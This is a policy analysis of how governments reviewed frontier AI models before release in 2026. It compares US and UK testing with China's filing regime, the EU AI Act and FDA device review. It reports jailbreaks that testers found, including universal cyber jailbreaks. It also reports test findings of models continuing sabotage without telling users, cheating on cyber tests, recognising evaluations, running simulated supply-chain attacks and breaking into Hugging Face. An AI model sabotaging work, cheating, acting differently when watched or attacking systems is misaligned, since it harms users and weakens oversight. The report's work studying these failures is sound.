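Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of partner organisations at around 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

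Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, the technical case for the shutdown was weak.

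Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic also had to agree to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases later models. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Therefore, although the controls had ended, Anthropic had less freedom in deciding how to release its next model than it had with its last one.

The 18 days are difficult to divide between technical work and negotiation because Anthropic's timeline doesn't show when it finished the classifier or when CAISI finished testing it. But the classifier was for Fable 5, so it probably wasn't why Mythos 5 stayed offline for two weeks. Officials mainly had to decide which organisations could use Mythos 5, and during that time cyber defenders lacked Anthropic's best tool for finding flaws in their systems.

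### What CAISI's results had to do with it

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, but it seems to have had little say. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Officials briefed CAISI's head, Chris Fall, on the model's technical capabilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

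This account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and people who lose an internal argument often call the winners political. But it is consistent with the dates. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch and did not stop it, and the directive followed a report from a private company three days after the launch.

CAISI may have had more influence on the decision to lift the restrictions than on the decision to impose them. Its test of the new classifier gave officials a technical reason to lift them. But hiring more testers would probably not have brought Fable 5 back much sooner, because nothing in these accounts suggests that a shortage of testers delayed its return. England's building regulator had a similar but less political problem, with suppliers' assessments taking only a small part of the total time.

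### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect the government to approve each customer. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to restrict the launch. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June.

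OpenAI complied but wrote in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

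CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the lifting of the limits. The National Cancer Institute's review board had similarly sped up by bringing a trial's leaders into its meetings. OpenAI got what a source called the green light on 7 July and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

The public launch came 13 days after the limited one. The government accounted for at most 11 of those days, since the last two came after the green light. It may have caused even less delay, because OpenAI might have staggered the release anyway. The safety report for OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is dated 3 September, 69 days after the limited launch, so the restricted period took up about a fifth of that interval.

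The extra days were useful for safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, explains that four private organisations began attacking its safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month. If OpenAI had launched the model to everyone on 26 June, these testers would have had 23 days before the launch. They had up to 36, and by the launch OpenAI had fixed everything they found. That is an improvement on the testing of o3 in 2025, when some testers reportedly had less than a week. However, OpenAI could have given the testers the longer period without a government request.

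| Model | Government testing before release | Wait for a free tester | From restriction to permission | From permission to access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Within the last few weeks | Unknown | 18 days | 1 day |
| Mythos 5, for selected US organisations | Length unknown | Unknown | 14 days | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Within about a month of previews | Unknown | Up to 11 days | 2 days |

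In all three cases, the time from restriction to permission includes both testing and political decisions. For GPT-5.6, testing probably accounts for more of it, since CAISI ran additional tests during the restriction. But Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to approve the model, and a model that needs several approvals has to wait for the slowest office. Adding testers at CAISI would not shorten that wait if another office were the last to approve.

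### Voluntary on paper

The White House denies that it approved anything. Just before the public launch of GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the Commerce Department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 was the first American frontier model to launch under a government-managed access list.

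In practice, the review of GPT-5.6 worked as a gateway. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but its main rival had just lost two models to a directive that took effect immediately. OpenAI thought the process was bad but followed it as "the strongest path to broader availability". The threat of such a directive can give a voluntary review most of the force of a mandatory one.

The review also involved several parts of government rather than a single gateway. The White House offices made the request, CAISI did the testing, and the Commerce Secretary wanted the rest of the government to agree. The June delays are therefore poor evidence against giving one body the whole job. They might even be evidence for it, since one office with a clear mandate could have told both companies what it needed and when it would decide. No comparable case exists to test that idea.

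Two interventions in one month show that a government with no licensing law can still hold back a frontier model for two or three weeks, but they can't establish how long such reviews usually take. Both happened under the same administration, before it had finished its rules. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, so officials might treat another company differently. And reporters notice the models that officials stop much more than those that pass without trouble.

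### The August framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these reviews. The White House announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but it would not publish the framework or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified only the benchmark and its threshold, but an official said that the other parts being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

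Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. Various officials take part in the review, rather than a single office. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with a detailed log of everyone who uses it.

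Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant, because early versions can differ from the final product, a problem that critics had raised about OpenAI's testing in 2025. But it also makes delay more likely, because the lab has less of its own work left to do during the review. A full 30-day review that didn't overlap with any of that work would have taken more than two-fifths of the 69 days between GPT-5.6's limited launch and the report on GPT-6 Astra.

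The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller labs did not know whether the rules would apply to them or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

Five Democratic senators had complained about this kind of uncertainty in a letter to senior officials on 3 August. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an explanation within 30 days, MeriTalk reports. They argued that companies in the United States and abroad might switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without warning. They also asked for a public framework in law, which several later bills would provide. The senators were criticising a rival party's government and gave no data to support their prediction about customers. But AI investors and executives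 had made a similar complaint in June.

Only the companies that have seen a secret framework can use it to plan, which leaves out their customers and any smaller lab that may cross the threshold next year. Outsiders also can't check whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

### Releases since the framework

There is much less information about the models released since August. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on its evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. It is unclear how long US agencies had the model or whether their review changed its launch date.

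The same is true of Meta's Muse Wonder, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which all came out in October or November. Even a full 30-day review could have run alongside a lab's own final checks without delaying the release, so it would be a mistake to count these models as ones that passed through the framework quickly or as ones that escaped it.

At least one delay that autumn came from a developer. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in September because of security worries, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). A longer gap between releases therefore does not by itself show that government review is slow.

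### UK AISI: more resources and no power to block

UK AISI can't stop a release either, but it is much bigger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At almost six times that, the British budget is nearly $90 million. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, an eighth of the British total, which implies a similar British budget of about $80 million. Its CAISI figure probably leaves out the loan.

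UK AISI also has closer ties to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. By contrast, in June CAISI lost its permission to publish model assessments.

The best public evidence of what UK AISI's reviews achieve comes from its review of GPT-5.6. The institute tested the model's safeguards over several rounds and reported its findings so that OpenAI could fix problems between rounds. Testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring system and the exact wording of its policies, and could see immediately whether the system had flagged an attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, meaning methods that work across many different forbidden requests. Finding one often took only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full abilities.

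OpenAI had already spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks, and its defences reduced the success rate of the best universal jailbreak it found that way from 10% to zero. UK AISI still bypassed the defences. Some of its testing rounds may have come before the last fixes, but this is good evidence that a second evaluator with different methods can find flaws that the first one misses. It supports the point from screening theory that another reviewer is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's.

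OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, then launched the model although UK AISI expected to find more like them. A reviewer with the power to block the launch would have had to decide whether the risk of further jailbreaks was acceptable. OpenAI defended the launch by arguing that GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target alone, and that real attackers lack the inside information that UK AISI had. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because some attackers can spend far more than a few hours trying.

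The two June cases look inconsistent. According to Anthropic, the government shut down Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, and nobody had found a universal one by the end of June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after testers had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. A difference in capability doesn't obviously explain this, since a source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like". However, OpenAI had at least dealt with the specific jailbreaks before the public launch, whereas Fable 5 was already on the market when officials learned of Amazon's report.

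One problem is that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has started to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score low on what it adds. UK AISI's jailbreaks would score high on the range of attacks they work for, and their score for ease of discovery would depend on how much the testers' special access had helped. A government tester could adopt a scale like this in a few weeks, and it would probably do more to make decisions consistent than a longer review period would.

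UK AISI also looked for misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 itself. It found no confirmed case in which the model sabotaged AI safety research without prompting. When testers started the model partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, usually without telling the user. The model tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the cyber tests, and on one impossible task it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at UK AISI. The testers warned that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, which limits how far the reassuring results apply to ordinary use.

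CAISI has fewer public results than UK AISI. According to Transformer, the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 included sections on cyber tests by both organizations. The contrast is probably somewhat unfair to CAISI, because some of its work is classified, and a tester given a model without safeguards can measure the model's capabilities but has no safeguards to break. But developers can only fix flaws that someone reports to them, and UK AISI has reported more, judging by the published record.

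The length of UK AISI's access is harder to establish than its results. Anthropic tested with outside groups over the weeks before launch, and OpenAI describes several rounds of testing without dating them. The only firm start date for GPT-5.6 is 3 June, when private testers began, and UK AISI may have started earlier or later. It is therefore impossible to say how many flaws UK AISI finds per week of access, or how many it would miss if US agencies had exclusive access for the first few weeks, as the White House requested in September.

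That request came at a bad time. Late that month, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out software supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of its simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The model invented fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects, but it touched no real systems. The results appeared almost four weeks after the date on OpenAI's safety report.

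## Registration, conformity and device rules that already bind AI systems

Governments have reviewed too few frontier models, and published too few dates, for anyone to measure the process well. More than a thousand AI products have gone through each of two other gateways, China's filing for public generative AI services and the FDA's review of medical devices that use AI. The European Union's AI Act creates a third, but the EU has postponed the date when developers must pass it.

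### What a Chinese filing involves

Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering most kinds of generative AI to the public in mainland China. The rule applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes voice assistants in cars. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's guide, explains that the rule does not cover research or tools used only by a company's own staff.

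A full filing has four main steps:

1. The company checks its training data, tests the model and writes a safety assessment.
2. It applies through the regulator's provincial office, which can ask for more material. Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, notes that the exact process varies by province.
3. The file goes to the national regulator, and other national bodies may review it too. Several did for a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*.
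4. The regulator adds the service to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

An app that directly calls a model already on the list needs only a lighter registration with the local office. The full filing is therefore a single mandatory gateway with regional intake offices, while many local offices handle the lighter registration.

The company does most of the testing itself. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces the standard for the safety assessment, which took effect in February 2024. The standard requires a library of banned keywords, one bank of questions to test the model's answers and another to test its refusals, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions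 lists most of the pass marks.

| What the company checks | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| 4,000 items of training data, read by people | 96% acceptable |
| A tenth of the training data, scanned by software | 98% acceptable |
| 1,000 answers from the model | 90% acceptable |
| 300 questions the model should refuse | 95% refused |
| 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is unusual. It stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything, so the standard measures whether a model is too cautious as well as too permissive.

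A sample of 1,000 answers measures a model's average behaviour quite precisely. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of passing. But the sample is nearly useless for detecting rare failures. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of giving none in the test, and even if it gave one, it could still pass with 99 more bad answers. A tester would need about 30,000 answers with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

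The questions are also mostly about the content of the model's output. They cover political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and accuracy in sensitive services. A company could pass without learning whether its model can find and exploit software flaws, which is the main ability American and British testers look for.

### Has the filing become a bottleneck?

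Critics of American pre-release review often cite China as a warning. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that China's light registration requirement became a licensing regime once regulators began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also argues that such rules can become a bottleneck for AI development. Regulators can have a veto without causing a bottleneck, so the two claims need separate tests.

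ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two scholars who disagree about whether registration gives regulators a veto. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration "more like a licensing regime". Both may be right for different products, because an app built on a listed model has a much easier route than a new model. The veto seems real for a new model, since the company can't lawfully launch the service until it is listed.

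The evidence on the bottleneck is better. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the regulator's running totals for 2023 and 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the total for June 2026. The October figures are from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) gives the number of registered apps for 2024.

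| End of | Services filed so far | New filings a month since the previous row | Apps registered so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 |

Throughput has more than tripled since 2024, and it rose after demand did. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 set off a surge of investment in Chinese AI. The regulator completed 44 filings in the first three months of that year, going by the total in CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), and 192 in the next five, according to China Daily. The rate is uneven, though. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48 in January and February 2026, a period that included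 the Lunar New Year holiday.

A rising number of approvals doesn't prove that waits are short. The regulator publishes completed filings, but not submissions, refusals or withdrawals. If companies submitted 100 services a month and the regulator completed 64, the backlog would grow by 36 a month while the published total kept rising. Similarly, England's building regulator made faster decisions in 2026 while its backlog grew.

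Beijing, which accounts for about a quarter of the filings, is the only place with a reported average time. Officials there told a press conference in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The city's total then rose from 216 to 325 by late October (Sina, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). At that rate of nearly 14 a month, Little's law implies about 27 pending files with a two-month average, compared with about 55 with a four-month average. The officials were promoting their own work, and their average may leave out the time a company spends preparing. But two months is short compared with the other gateways that publish times, and Stern also recommended guidance before submission for new medical devices.

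Some companies wait far longer. Apple received approval for its AI features on 15 July 2026, a year after it finished the Chinese version, according to The Business Times' *Apple gets approval for iPhone AI in China with Alibaba, Baidu*. By then Apple was about to replace the system with a new assistant, on which it still had to work with the regulator. A delay can therefore make an approval partly obsolete. Apple's wait is a poor guide to the average, though, because Apple is a prominent American company and was waiting during a trade dispute between the United States and China.

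Foreign models face the highest barrier. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide, says a model run from abroad can't realistically serve the Chinese public. Foreign companies usually connect their products to a listed Chinese model instead, as Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and BMW have done. A Chinese subsidiary can also file its own model, and Siemens completed such a filing in December 2025. Some American labs refuse to serve China anyway, so the filing isn't the only reason their models are missing. But a count of rejections would leave out any good model that was never submitted.

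Loesel is therefore probably right about the veto, at least for new models, but the figures don't fit a general bottleneck in 2026. The list mixes major chatbots with car assistants, so an average over all of them could still hide a long wait for a leading lab's new model.

### What the filing misses

In 2026, China's police inspected AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration, so the results are a rare check on a gateway's approvals. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms inspected* (2026). More than 200 services had not undergone the security grading that a separate cybersecurity law requires.

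ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports further technical findings. Attackers could bypass some models' safeguards and extract personal data, access keys or internal passwords. Some services did not properly check who was using them. One leading developer left the training and qualifications of its data labellers entirely to suppliers. The police concluded that most operators still focused on reducing wrong answers and had little verifiable control over outputs and data. They also warned that filing is a condition of entry and doesn't prove that a model is safe.

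The 60% can't be read as a rate of false approval, because the police didn't publish how many companies they inspected or how they chose them. They may have started with the suspicious ones. A "problem" could be a missing document. Some of the companies had only registered an app, which involves less scrutiny, and others may have become careless after they passed. The police also have an interest in showing that their own inspections are necessary. Still, a full filing is supposed to examine training data, so problems there damage the gateway's reputation more than flaws it wasn't meant to catch.

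One would expect this pattern when companies know the test in advance. They pass by giving acceptable answers, and they put their effort into producing them.

Other products skip the gateway. A national campaign that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in its first phase, and one of its main targets was failure to file or register. The total includes products with other violations, so it doesn't show how many had skipped the filing. But only about 2,200 services and apps were on the public lists by October. The police found that many companies wrongly assumed a listed model covered everything built on it.

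Updates are the least visible part of the filing system. Changing a prompt or connecting a listed model to a company's documents doesn't normally require a new filing. Substantial retraining may, but the rules set no numerical threshold for "substantial". In September and October 2026, the regulator announced 133 new filings and a change to one existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, or clear updates informally. Apple's Chinese version, for example, uses Alibaba's technology as a filter that works with the government to approve continuing updates. Even so, companies update generative AI so often that one recorded change in two months can't cover much of it.

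China adopted a more detailed national standard in 2025. In a note to its translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Europe's postponed checks

The EU AI Act takes a different approach, because most of the systems it regulates never go to an outside reviewer. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or acts as a safety component in a machine. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. As passed in 2024, the Act has three routes:

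- Developers of most standalone systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, assess themselves.
- Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess themselves if they fully apply official technical standards. Otherwise they generally need an outside certifier.
- For AI inside a product that already needs a certifier under another law, such as many medical devices, the product's certifier checks the AI requirements as well.

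The rules for standalone systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) attributes the change to unfinished technical standards. The deal almost collapsed the week before, when German chancellor Friedrich Merz, supported by France and Italy, pushed to exempt regulated products entirely.

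Missing standards slow a gateway in two ways. Developers don't know exactly what evidence will satisfy the law, so they can't prepare it early. And a biometric developer with no standard to apply can't self-assess, so more files go to certifiers, who also lack a standard to judge them by. The European standards bodies were originally supposed to finish the standards by April 2025.

The supply of certifiers is another constraint. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that approve certifiers, and many were late. The 52 medical device certifiers are the obvious candidates to review medical AI, but they must also show that they have the expertise the AI Act requires, and many already have long queues. Even if the standards had been ready, the dates might have slipped for lack of certifiers.

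Europe's delay postpones the checks while developers keep selling their systems, whereas critics of gateways usually fear that reviews will hold products up. As passed, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start lets more systems avoid the assessment permanently.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office, but they don't need a certificate or permission before release. The May agreement kept that framework, so EU law still has no pre-release gateway for frontier models. There are also no measured review times for high-risk AI in Europe yet.

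### AI medical devices at the FDA

The FDA has the longest record. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts six AI-enabled devices authorised in 2015 and 223 in 2023. The agency's public list passed 1,000 devices in December 2024 and had about 1,250 by July 2025. Roughly three-quarters are for radiology, such as software that marks a possible bleed on a brain scan.

About 97% of these devices reached the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, rather than prove from scratch that it works. This means the device must have the same intended use and be at least as safe and effective. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

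Comparing a device with an earlier one makes review fairly quick. The FDA aims to decide nearly all 510(k) submissions within 90 days, excluding the time a manufacturer spends answering its questions. Including that time, review of AI devices typically takes about five months, whereas Stern's figures imply about 28 months for the first high-risk device of its kind.

However, similarity to an earlier device can be a weak guarantee of safety. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the chains of earlier devices behind AI clearances in *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third led back to a device with no AI in it. Performance can also decline along a chain. Suppose reviewers accept a device that misses 5% more cases than its predecessor because the difference is too small to detect in the data. After ten such steps, the newest device would miss 63% more cases than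 the first.

Many clearances rest on little clinical evidence. In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study of 903 AI devices, Windecker and colleagues found that the public documents reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that there had been none for 24%. Most of the studies that described their design used existing patient records, and very few randomly assigned patients.

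Lee, Dai and colleagues connected this to recalls in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). Of 950 devices authorised by late 2024, 60 had been recalled a total of 182 times, most commonly because of a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly could be one reason.

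Limited validation is a plausible cause of early recalls, because testing on real patients is a good way to find measurement errors. But the study is observational, and with only 60 recalled devices, it is hard to separate the effect of validation from the effects of company and device type. Large public companies probably sell more units to more hospitals, so users have more chances to notice a fault. Some recalls may concern hardware or ordinary software bugs that a clinical study wouldn't have caught. A recall can also be just a software update, and a device with no recall may have errors nobody has noticed.

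The recall record suggests that some faults the FDA could have found in advance reached patients, and that a five-month review can be shallow if the file contains little evidence. There is no sign that most of the agency's approvals were wrong, since about 94% of the devices had no recall.

### Speed, depth and typical errors

| | China's filing | EU conformity assessment | FDA device review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
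| Recent volume | About 64 services a month | None required yet | 223 devices in 2023 |
| Typical total time | Two months in Beijing, by officials' account | Not yet measurable | About five months |
| Who produces the evidence | Mostly the company | The developer | The manufacturer |
| What reviewers know best | The model's answers to sensitive questions | Will depend on the route | Performance for a stated medical use |
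| Likeliest false approvals | Services with weak security or poor data controls | Self-assessed systems with faults the developer missed | Devices with little clinical testing |
| Likeliest false rejections | Foreign models and politically sensitive ones | Products stuck waiting for a certifier | New devices with no close predecessor |

China is the fastest of the three on the available figures, but its time comes from one city while the FDA's covers a whole country, and the two may be measured from different starting points. Reviewers at both gateways mainly examine evidence that companies have produced rather than testing everything themselves. This lets a limited staff handle a large volume, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the company's choice of tests and on its honesty.

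Having a single office or many reviewers doesn't explain much here. China and the United States each have one national decision-maker and have handled growing volumes, while Europe's more distributed system was not ready on time. How much evidence each reviewer demands and whether there is a settled standard for judging it seem more important. This reading is tentative because it rests on only three cases in very different political systems.

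### Models that change and have no single use

No sample of patients or bank of 1,000 questions can cover everything a general-purpose model does, so a tester has to choose which dangers to look for.

China partly avoids the problem by reviewing each model once and leaving the apps built on it to local offices. From July to October 2026, those offices registered about 89 apps a month, which the national regulator would otherwise have handled on top of its 64 filings. An AI gateway in the United States or Britain could divide the work similarly, testing the base model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and lightly checking how each app uses it. The main risk, as the police findings show, is that companies building on the model may assume someone else has already done the safety work.

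Clearance by similarity is a more doubtful precedent. It would be quick for a minor update, but frontier labs launch new models because they can do things the last ones couldn't. Small updates could also add up to a large change, as they can with medical devices. A gateway could limit this drift by comparing every version with a fixed threshold, such as a limit on how much the model helps a novice carry out a biological attack, rather than with the previous version.

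Both existing gateways leave out internal use. A Chinese company doesn't need to file a model it keeps for its own research, and the FDA reviews devices that manufacturers sell. That makes sense when the danger comes from a chatbot's published answers or a device a hospital buys, but it is a serious gap for frontier models, because a lab's agents can cause harm before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

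Existing rules also fall some way short of the tests that frontier models seem to need. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led jointly by researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge, recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems may do. The assessment covers arrangements on paper, so the share with working controls could be lower.

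Frequent updates would probably strain a frontier gateway more than the number of new models would. If five labs each released two new models a year, an office that could complete 20 full reviews annually would run at 50% utilisation. If each lab also made one update a month that needed a full review, the office would receive 70 submissions a year and fall far behind. If it exempted every update, a dangerous change could reach the public without review. China has not published a numerical rule for deciding which updates need a full review, despite three years of experience and more than a thousand filings.

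## How review pipelines are designed to limit delay and error

If updates would fill most of a frontier gateway's queue, the simplest remedy is to fully review fewer of them. A gateway can also limit how long a review may take, bring in other reviewers, start earlier or pay for more capacity. Each of these changes can create a new way for a dangerous model to get through.

### Fewer full reviews

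The office in the queueing examples can complete 20 reviews a year. With 19 submissions, the average total time is 12 months. If the office exempts 30% of them, about 13 remain and the average falls to about 1.8 months.

That is still too slow for a 30-day deadline, which about 58% of the remaining submissions would miss. Even without a queue, about 19% of reviews in the simple model would miss the deadline because they take more than 30 days of work.

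The time saved also depends on which submissions the office exempts. Minor updates are the obvious ones to exempt, but they take less time to review than new models. If each exempt submission would have taken only 6 days, the remaining reviews would average about 23.5 days instead of 18. The office could then complete only about 15.5 reviews a year, and the average total time would be 5.4 months, three times the estimate from counting submissions alone.

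Most proposals first limit which developers the rules cover. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and Trahan has since revised, defined a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside assessor. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations by companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

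Officials can check these figures quickly, but they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a small developer could build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Anthropic suggests that it may eventually make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train could escape the assessment until Congress changed the law.

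A capability threshold avoids that problem, but someone must first test a model to determine whether it needs further testing. A short screening test can miss abilities that a longer one would find, as METR warned about its own work on o3. Khan adds that any threshold can become a barrier for a startup about to cross it, depending on where it is set and who pays for compliance.

### Changes to a model already reviewed

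OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't propose any. In the July FRONTIER text, a modification is substantial if it significantly changes how a developer deploys the model and makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples include releasing the model's weights or adding a feature. This definition is partly circular, since developers would use it to decide whether a new assessment is necessary. The bill would give officials 180 days to write more specific criteria.

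Anthropic's framework has a more useful test, although it determines when a developer must publish a safety report rather than when a reviewer must look again. A new report is due if a model is materially more capable in a risk area than any the developer has deployed before, or if the developer deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar or greater capability. The second condition would catch a dangerous change that capability tests miss. But the first compares each model with its predecessors, so small improvements could add up without triggering a report, as can happen with medical devices.

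The FDA has tried to solve the update problem by approving some changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a change plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed method.

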